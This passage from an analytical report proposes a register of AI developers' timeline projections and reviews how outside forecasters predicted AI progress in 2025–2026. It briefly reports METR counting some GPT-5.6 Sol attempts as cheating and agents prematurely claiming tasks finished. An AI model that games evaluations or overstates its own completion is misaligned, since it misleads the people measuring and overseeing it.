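7. Log every later change to the statement or the criteria, with its date, and never overwrite the old text.

Extracting the event from a projection is hard because people use the same words for different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that someone discussing AI "timelines" might be predicting. They include the development of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point at which humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research. A company could correctly predict when a system will have certain abilities but be wrong by years about when its effects will follow.

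Asking the developer for corrections has a risk too. The company knows what it meant, but it has a reason to prefer whichever reading makes it look right, and that reason gets stronger as the deadline approaches. A clarification made a month after the statement is helpful, but one made a month before the deadline is closer to a new projection, and the registrar should record it as one.

### Which statements deserve most weight

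Government submissions, securities filings and published policies are the strongest evidence of what a company stands behind, because several people usually approve them and the company can't later say that a journalist misquoted it. In the United States, investors can also sue over materially misleading statements in a company's IPO filing. Interviews and social media posts are the weakest evidence, since the speaker may be improvising or giving a personal view.

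None of this makes the official statements more likely to come true. A submission to government is usually lobbying, and a company asking for urgent action has a reason to make the technology sound close. Lawyers make filings more cautious, with lists of things that "may" happen.

Official statements aren't necessarily precise, either. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, as Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company's safety policy defines the threshold fairly exactly. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. But "may imminently" gives neither a date nor a probability. A register would keep both this statement and the amended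 filing from about a week later, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

### What Anthropic told the White House

Anthropic (2025) submitted its recommendations to the Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 6, 2025, but did not quite tell the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a blog post about the submission, and credited it to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As Redwood Research noticed, Amodei had been more cautious.

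| Where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026" | None; Amodei adds that it could take much longer |
| Submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| Submission, first page | "will be built during this Administration" | January 20, 2029 |
| Blog post | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | First half of 2027, read generously |

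If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the blog post's projection will have failed, but the submission's "as soon as" projection won't have, because it only gives an early date when powerful AI might arrive. However, the submission also contains an unqualified prediction for January 2029, which the blog post leaves out.

So a registrar who relied only on the most official document would record a weaker claim about 2027 than the one Anthropic put on its website. It is better to make separate entries and note which document each came from. The sentence in the blog post is unlikely to have been a slip, since it was still on Anthropic's website in late November 2026. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also confirmed in September 2025 that something like it remained the company's view.

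### Turning words into probabilities

American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

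Defining the words does not fully solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" in its reports as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers' interpretations still departed from these definitions, even when readers had them in front of them.

Developers haven't defined the words in their projections at all, so a registrar's best option is to ask for a number. If the company won't give one, the registrar could ask a few dozen readers what number the sentence implies, well before anyone knows the outcome, and record the range of their answers. A single figure would suggest more precision than the sentence had.

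In his November 2025 Redwood Research post on Anthropic's projection, Ryan Greenblatt had to infer probabilities from the company's wording himself. He thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50%, while words like "could" suggested about 25%. He took the sentence about "this Administration" to mean perhaps 80% by January 2029, and he settled on about 50% for early 2027. If powerful AI does not arrive by early 2027, the result will favour his own 6% forecast by a factor of about 1.9 with Anthropic's probability at 50%, but only about 1.25 with it at 25%.

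Sam Altman used the word "plausible" in October 2025 when OpenAI set out its dates for automating AI research, and that word is even harder to check. Events with a 10% chance and a 60% chance can both be called plausible, so no single outcome counts for or against the speaker. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dates as internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". An accurate register would record the event and the dates and leave the probability blank.

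### Greenblatt's test for "powerful AI"

Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines, use every interface available to a human doing digital work, reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control equipment in the physical world. Two sensible people could disagree about whether the same model meets this definition.

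Greenblatt asked instead what such a system would be able to automate. Working mainly from the longer description in Amodei's essay, Redwood Research proposed three criteria:

- AI R&D: AI systems could advance AI with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as progress would go with human labour.
- Scientific research: in most relevant fields, AI systems could do virtually all the remote work at any given company or laboratory, once they had enough context.
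- Office work: AI systems could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, and there would be enough copies to take on a substantial share of that work in America (he suggests, with a question mark, more than 25%).

He would call the projection clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, since he thinks "early 2027" most naturally means the first four months.

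Greenblatt's test is a big improvement on the original, but under it, it's clearer when Anthropic would be wrong than when it would be right. Suppose that in June 2027 AI systems can automate AI R&D but not most office work. The projection isn't clearly false, because the systems meet one of the test's three criteria. But Greenblatt says only that AI R&D automation is the minimum Anthropic must have meant, not that it would be enough to make the projection true. A registrar could avoid a dispute over the result by making each criterion a separate question.

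The criteria also need a rule for secret systems. Anthropic projected that powerful AI would exist, not that anyone would release it, so the resolver might have no public evidence on the day of the deadline. Greenblatt expects strong evidence to come out soon afterwards. The resolver could wait a fixed period, such as six months, and then count only systems that existed before the deadline.

Greenblatt asked readers to correct him if he had misread the projection. Whoever runs a register would do this more formally, by writing to the company and publishing any reply.

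### Milestones on the way

Waiting until July 2027 to check Anthropic's projection isn't much use to anyone who has to plan for powerful AI, so Greenblatt also worked out what 2026 should look like if Anthropic were right. He started from the scenario *AI 2027* and moved its equivalent of powerful AI from September 2027 to March 2027. He also judged that AI in October 2025 had only reached the level the scenario gave for June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 months of real time, so each step had to take about 60% as long as it did in the scenario.

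| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI could do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually complete tasks that take many months; do most of a junior research engineer's job with some management |
| December 2026 | No single figure in his description | Do all or virtually all research engineering, much faster than humans |

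A 3x speed-up means AI is as useful to the company as having every research engineer work three times as fast, including in meetings. In Greenblatt's timeline, full AI R&D automation follows in February 2027 and powerful AI in March.

Greenblatt wrote these milestones himself because he knew of almost no intermediate predictions by Anthropic, apart from Amodei's about how much code AI would write. He also assumed fairly smooth progress. If Anthropic had been counting on a sudden breakthrough in early 2027, little progress by June 2026 would not have been evidence against its projection. The register should therefore record the milestones in a separate field as an outsider's interpretation, and nobody should mark Anthropic down for missing them.

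Greenblatt himself expected much slower progress, mainly because of the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast.

Even a numerical milestone is hard to check without agreement on what to count. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that research engineering had already sped up by about 1.75 times. That was close to the March milestone and matched Greenblatt's end-of-year forecast about eight months early. Anthropic had reported a figure of 4 times from a staff survey, which would have put it past the June milestone. Greenblatt thought this figure very unlikely if it measured the same thing as his, and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what question the staff had answered.

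By November the estimates were much higher. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, reasons that researchers must be sped up by far more than 2 times to produce this, because progress also depends on computing power and good ideas get harder to find. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported. Cotra's estimate covers all research labour, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 5 times that Greenblatt tentatively estimated for engineers in September.

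Another rough comparison supports the same conclusion. On Greenblatt's compressed calendar, November 2026 corresponds to late February 2027 in the original scenario, so Anthropic would need to be three to four months ahead of *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead. METR's range is so wide that a difference of one or two months means little. A large speed-up also would not show that AI can do all of research engineering, which the December milestone requires.

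### Who has changed their mind

Greenblatt has publicly revised his views several times, which makes him a good test of the change log. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved his estimate of the chance of full AI R&D automation within three years, which had been around 25% at the start of the year. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

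He also explained his error. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about 4 times as long as METR's if the results could be checked easily and with few resources, but the real figure seemed to be around 20.

Logging this revision as a move from 15% to 30% would mistake a change of definition for a change in Greenblatt's view. He gave 30% for a milestone he calls "parity", at which a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% for full automation, which is harder.

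The register should keep his 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 as the forecast he made in November 2025. Neither figure replaces it, even though he would presumably give a different number now. He had also said beforehand that he would raise the 6% to perhaps 15% if engineers were about 3 times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed multi-week tasks. Forecasters rarely write down in advance how they would revise a forecast, and a register should have room for it.

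Anthropic's position is less clear. Its March 2025 sentence is still online, but in June 2026 its *When AI builds itself* gave no date for AI that designs and develops its own successor, marking it "20XX?" on a timeline. It described such AI as "not inevitable" but said it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A month earlier, Jack Clark (2026) had written in his personal newsletter, *Import AI 455*, that he didn't expect automated AI R&D in 2026 and gave it a 30% chance for 2027. If powerful AI has to be able to automate AI R&D, as Greenblatt thinks, Clark must have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 well under 50%. But Clark may not accept that reading, and he was writing for himself. Whoever keeps the log should note the tension but not record a revision, because Anthropic never made one.

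### The definition in December 2026

The blog post's projection is still open, and the parts of Anthropic's definition are in very different states.

AI has already proved major open theorems, which is evidence of its intellectual ability. In one recent case, described by Clark in *Import AI 480*, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture in quantum computing theory. Such proofs would be enough to match a Nobel Prize winner in mathematics, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Anthropic named biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and only biology has anything like its own Nobel Prize. A resolver would have to decide whom to compare AI with in the other three fields, and theorems are little evidence about biology.

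Whether a system counts as able to use a digital worker's interfaces depends on how well it has to use them. Anthropic's submission required only that the system could handle text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet, and AI agents already do much of this. Amodei's essay sets a far higher bar, because it requires the system to use all of these more skillfully than the most capable humans.

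AI agents now seem largely able to work alone for days or weeks on some kinds of software. Redwood Research reported that in the spring of 2026, Greenblatt had agents do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large projects. Both projects were easy to check, and he had to nudge the agents when they decided too early that they had finished. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still had large gaps, in engineering as well as research. Models have improved since then, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone resolving a projection.

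Anthropic set no standard for a model's control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools. Sending instructions to one laboratory robot might be enough, or the model might have to run the whole laboratory. Greenblatt's criteria don't help here because they cover only work that people can do remotely.

AI R&D automation isn't in Anthropic's definition, but Greenblatt thinks it is the easiest criterion to judge, at least for people inside the companies. Doubling the pace while human researchers are still at work falls short of full automation, although Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early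 warning threshold. METR's evaluators had seen extensive private data, which Anthropic had the right to redact.

### A sample entry: Jack Clark's estimate for 2028

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark gave a 60% or higher chance in May 2026 that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark's essay describes the event in two ways. Near the start, he describes it as AI R&D with no human involved, by a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, he describes it as a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". A system that could plausibly build a successor is easier to achieve than one that demonstrably can, and training a model is only part of building one.

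His stated confidence also varies between "60%+" and "~60%" in the essay, and is "more likely than not" in his interview with Axios. In the interview he also said the system would make a *better* version of itself, which neither description in the essay requires.

The entry below uses the later description from the essay because it is more specific. That description requires a frontier model, since Clark expected a proof of concept with weaker models to come sooner. The log also includes an October 2026 lecture. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026) reports that Clark declared there that the singularity had already arrived. Nobody could check that claim, so it does not change his estimate.

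| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself" |
| Source and date | *Import AI 455*, May 4, 2026; archived copy attached |
| Speaker | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, in his own newsletter |
| Company's position | No endorsement of the figure on record; Anthropic's June 2026 text gives no date |
| Deadline | December 31, 2028 |
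| Probability | 60% (his words: "60%+" and "~60%"); also 30% for 2027 |
| Stated conditions | None attached to the probability |
| Counts as happening (draft) | One of the developer's most capable models trains a successor at least as capable as itself on tests chosen beforehand. After the first instruction, no human picks the methods, writes code or repairs a failed run. Humans may supply chips, power and permission to start. Unreleased models count. |
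| Counts as not happening (draft) | By June 30, 2029, the resolver has found no adequate evidence that a model had done this by the deadline |
| Open questions for Clark | Must the successor be better? Must the model design the training method or only carry it out? Would a demonstration short of a full training run count? |
| Developer's correction | Not yet requested; this is a sample entry |
| Change log | May 2026: "more likely than not", and a "better version", in the Axios interview. October 2026: lecture remark on the singularity, with no new probability reported. |

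## Making the outside forecast

Suppose a register lists Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that an AI model will train its own successor by the end of 2028. Someone outside Anthropic then has to estimate the probability of the same event. Their estimate will depend heavily on who they are and what they assume.

### Who should forecast

AI researchers and other specialists are the obvious candidates because they know the technology, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting it. Experts are also busy. Murphy and colleagues report that theirs spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which covered several questions.

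Superforecasters are people who have shown that they predict well. Most earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, and the rest on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that they stayed accurate for several years, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, the questions were about geopolitics, where it is often right to predict that little will change. A habit of predicting little change could hurt a forecaster when the subject is a technology that changes every few months.

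Specialist modellers turn their assumptions into a small mathematical model, so readers can see which assumption produced the answer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model needs only three numbers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's were:

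- AI makes the company's engineers 2 times as fast today.
- The extra speed (the multiplier minus 1) doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20.

The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At 5 months each, that's 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo used 5 months partly because other researchers he respects thought the growth was slower.

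Open platforms let anyone take part, so they attract many forecasters at low cost but don't control who joins. AI Digest recruited 421 people for a survey about AI progress in 2025, mostly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The sample was hardly neutral, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

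AI models can forecast too, and they are cheap enough to cover a register with hundreds of entries. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. On a test of real-world questions, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gave GPT-4 a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, 0.101. Both models are now very old. One reader of the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for using them together with AI, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

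Using AI models to make shadow forecasts creates an additional problem, because many of the best models come from the companies whose projections need checking. For example, few people would accept a forecast about Anthropic as an outside view if it came from Claude, which Anthropic develops.

Each group has a different weakness, so it makes sense to ask at least two and publish their answers separately. If experts say 40% and superforecasters say 10%, a reader learns more from seeing both numbers than from a blend.

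### Combining the answers

The usual way to combine a group's forecasts is to take the median, the middle answer. Another method is to average the log odds. You turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), take the natural logarithm, average the results and convert the average back into a probability.

Suppose five forecasters answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%. Their log odds are −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, which average −1.04. That corresponds to odds of 0.355 to 1, or a probability of 26%. The table also shows what happens if the most sceptical forecaster switches from 5% to 0.1%.

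| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer changed to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Simple average | 31% | 30% |
| Average of log odds | 26% | 14% |

One person can't move the median, whether that person is a crank or well informed. The log-odds method gives one person more influence, because it treats 0.1% as a much stronger claim than 5%. It also needs a floor, since a single answer of 0% would make the group's forecast 0%. For a small panel the median is safer. The organisers should announce their method before they see the answers, because the five answers in the last column could support 14%, 20% or 30%, depending on the method.

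Organisers can also misread their own question. The expert panel's 23% for the "rapid" scenario was an expected share of votes, and someone could give that answer while being nearly certain that most members would choose a different scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it had presented the result.

### How often to update

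The AI Futures Project tries to update its forecasts every quarter. Its authors' forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it was November 2027.

Even a quarter can be too long to wait between forecasts. In mid-January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

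Frequent revision gives readers the best current estimate, but a forecaster who changes the predicted date every quarter will eventually give one that is close to correct. The fairest comparison for a developer's projection is the outsider's first forecast, made within a few weeks of that projection, because both were predicting equally far ahead. The register can list later forecasts as dated revisions.

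It also helps to ask the same people the same question again, so that a change in the panel's membership can't explain a change in the average. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Their averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters.

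### What the forecast has to beat

An outside forecast is only useful if it beats a rule that anyone could apply in a minute, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue. In AI, the trend rule is usually much harder to beat.

A trend line is less objective than it looks because the forecaster chooses its starting point and growth rate. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. If time horizons double every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, the figure for December 2026 is 4.8 × 2^(13/7), or about 17 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (Forecasting AI Futures, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at roughly three months, which would make the figure almost 100 hours. The baseline therefore has to be an exact formula, with its starting point and growth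 rate fixed beforehand, or each side will choose the values that make it look best.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel a starting figure of 1.5 hours for the longest 80% time horizon. Doubling every seven months, in line with the long-run trend, gives about 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which is what the median expert predicted. The trend would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The median expert's forecast therefore matched the trend for the first eight months and then fell well behind it. A developer who extended the trend beyond 2026 would have forecast much faster progress than these experts did.

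### Stating the conditions

Clark's projection could fail because AI turns out to be worse at research than he thought. It could also fail because chips run short, investors lose interest, a government intervenes or Anthropic decides to slow down.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown. She gives a milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. If she publishes only the 60% and the milestone isn't reached, she can say she was assuming no slowdown or, if there wasn't one, blame the chip supply. She can nearly always find some delay to point to, and if the milestone is reached, nobody will ask about her assumptions. Publishing the 60%, the 10% and the 30% rules out most of these excuses.

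Each condition also needs a threshold that an outsider can check. For Clark's projection, these might do:

- Computing supply: Anthropic's total computing power at least doubles each year.
- Funding: Anthropic doesn't cut its research spending for two consecutive quarters.
- Regulation: no law or court order blocks a major training run for more than three months.
- Deliberate slowdown: Anthropic doesn't pause its most advanced training for more than three months, for safety reasons or under an agreement with competitors.

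If a condition fails, the conditional forecast no longer applies, but the overall 45% forecast can still be scored. This is an advantage over central banks' conditional forecasts, which Faust and Leeper showed can leave readers with no idea what the bank actually expects.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't been clear about whether the dates in its earlier forecasts allowed for things like government intervention. Its supporting material implied that they did, but some of its authors had assumed they didn't. If a slowdown had delayed AI, nobody could have said whether those forecasts had failed.

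The group now forecasts what will happen if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". This is clearer, but a strict reader could say that almost any such forecast doesn't apply, because no company does everything as fast as it could. The November update assumes only that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is easier to check once someone has defined "substantial".

Computing supply alone can make a big difference to a forecast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated when AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It got a range of late 2027 to mid-2029, which moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030 when it allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

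A forecast can also be conditional on a test result. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate given each of several hypothetical evaluation results. Recording such forecasts makes it harder for a forecaster to dismiss a surprising result later.

### How outsiders did in 2025

The AI Digest survey is a good test because its questions had numerical answers at the end of the year. The starting scores for software repair and mathematics in this table include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results some respondents hadn't seen when they answered.

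| Question | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repair | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
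| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters beat a "no change" prediction on every question except the last, public concern, where predicting no change would have been much more accurate. They beat it narrowly on software repair, missing by 7 points when no change would have missed by 9.

To find out why respondents underestimated cybersecurity, Epoch AI read the explanations some of them had written. Some hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. The revenue error is partly explained by an out-of-date starting figure. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, which surprised respondents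 even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts therefore had a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to rank anyone, but the result doesn't suggest much skill at predicting what a developer will conclude about its own models. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could score that forecast.

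The AI Futures Project graded its own month-by-month scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it had predicted. If events that span 10 months in the scenario take 20 months in reality, the pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace in 2025 at roughly 65%. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on the software repair test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

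The 65% depends on how you average. The group first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, because seven of them were about computing power. The group reasonably wanted to keep one subject from dominating, and its choice made its own forecast look worse, but an outside grader with a fixed method would have been more convincing.

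A mistake in the group's published graph caused another ambiguity. Progress in 80% time horizons was 104% as fast as the group's forecasting model implied, but only 66% as fast as the graph showed. A register should store graphs as well as text, since readers will have relied on both.

By August 2026, the group had revised its estimate of the pace of progress to roughly 70–90% of what *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had forecast. It uses this estimate to correct its forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that coding would be automated 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Few other forecasters correct themselves so openly, but the method assumes that progress will keep lagging by the same proportion.

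Older forecasts did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and it announced the first accuracy results in September 2025. The superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025.

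### Where outsiders were too slow in 2026

AI progress soon outpaced the trend that Redwood Research had cited in November 2025 to argue against Anthropic's date for powerful AI. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, about nine months before the trend would have reached that length. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the 3 hours projected for the end of the year.

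METR added the model to its public chart on May 8, while the expert panel was still answering questions about the end of the year. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours at 80%, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Nearly all the progress they expected over eight months had happened before the survey closed.

The 50% figure is much less exact than it sounds. When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 95% confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had only estimated how long humans would need for some of them. Still, Planned Obsolescence reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so a small measurement error is unlikely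 to explain the whole surprise.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tasks. The blogger at Forecasting AI Futures had speculated about the future pace of development shortly before, but "completely failed to anticipate" the jump.

Some of the 2026 forecasts may be impossible to score exactly. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts it classified as cheating. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.) The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was too high by the first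 estimate and far too low by the second.

### Three forecasts from 2026

Outside opinion was still widely spread at the end of 2026, partly because forecasters were predicting different events.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
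| AI Futures Project, November | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Expert panel, April and May | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| Ege Erdil, November | Rapid self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
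| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The panel's "2050" assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the median 80% chance of that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives a rough overall probability of 40% by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, or about 20% overall. Demis Hassabis's "next five to 10 years", from August 2025, ends in 2035, so the typical expert probably gave his window less than a 20% chance.

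The panel's definition makes AGI later by requiring the AI to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its lower performance bar makes AGI earlier, because the AI only has to beat the 90th percentile of those professionals on 90% of their tasks, whereas the AI Futures Project's stronger milestone requires AI to beat the top experts. The panel also answered months before METR's inside look at Anthropic. Still, definitions and timing seem unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 years.

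In a conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether AI could keep making itself much better for long with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Erdil doubted it, and put the chance of such a feedback loop in the next three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, because he expects automated researchers to overcome many of today's limits, including how much data AI needs. Their predictions for 2027 should be much quicker to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

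Erdil works at Google DeepMind, so his forecast is not an outside one for that company. He had at least some inside knowledge and still expected slower progress than Kokotajlo, an outsider.

### What inside knowledge is worth

The best evidence that inside knowledge matters is the change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts between August and November 2026. In August, Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. In November, both thought that AI capable of replacing a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues name METR's investigation of Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change. They calculated from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

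Experienced forecasters moved their dates by a year or more because of one look inside a company. They may have overreacted, since METR's estimate was very uncertain, and nobody will know for some time whether the new dates are better. But outsiders had probably been missing something important.

Some inside knowledge goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its public announcement on April 7. Having seen the model gave them a big advantage in forecasting the next few months, but it would help much less with a forecast for 2028, which depends on models nobody has built and on whether research gets harder.

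Developers have also been wrong about things they could see well. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened by September, though he thought the case was somewhat complicated. Many of the outsiders' errors in 2026 were underestimates of progress. A developer's projection for the next year therefore deserves to be taken more seriously than an outside panel's scepticism alone would suggest, particularly if the developer has already built the system. For later dates, no track record yet justifies giving the developer's view extra weight.

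It also matters who reports the inside information. Outside forecasters discounted the fourfold speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff survey because they suspected that employees overestimate such speed-ups. They changed their forecast dates much more after METR saw the company's private data and made its own estimate.

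## Deciding whether a milestone was reached

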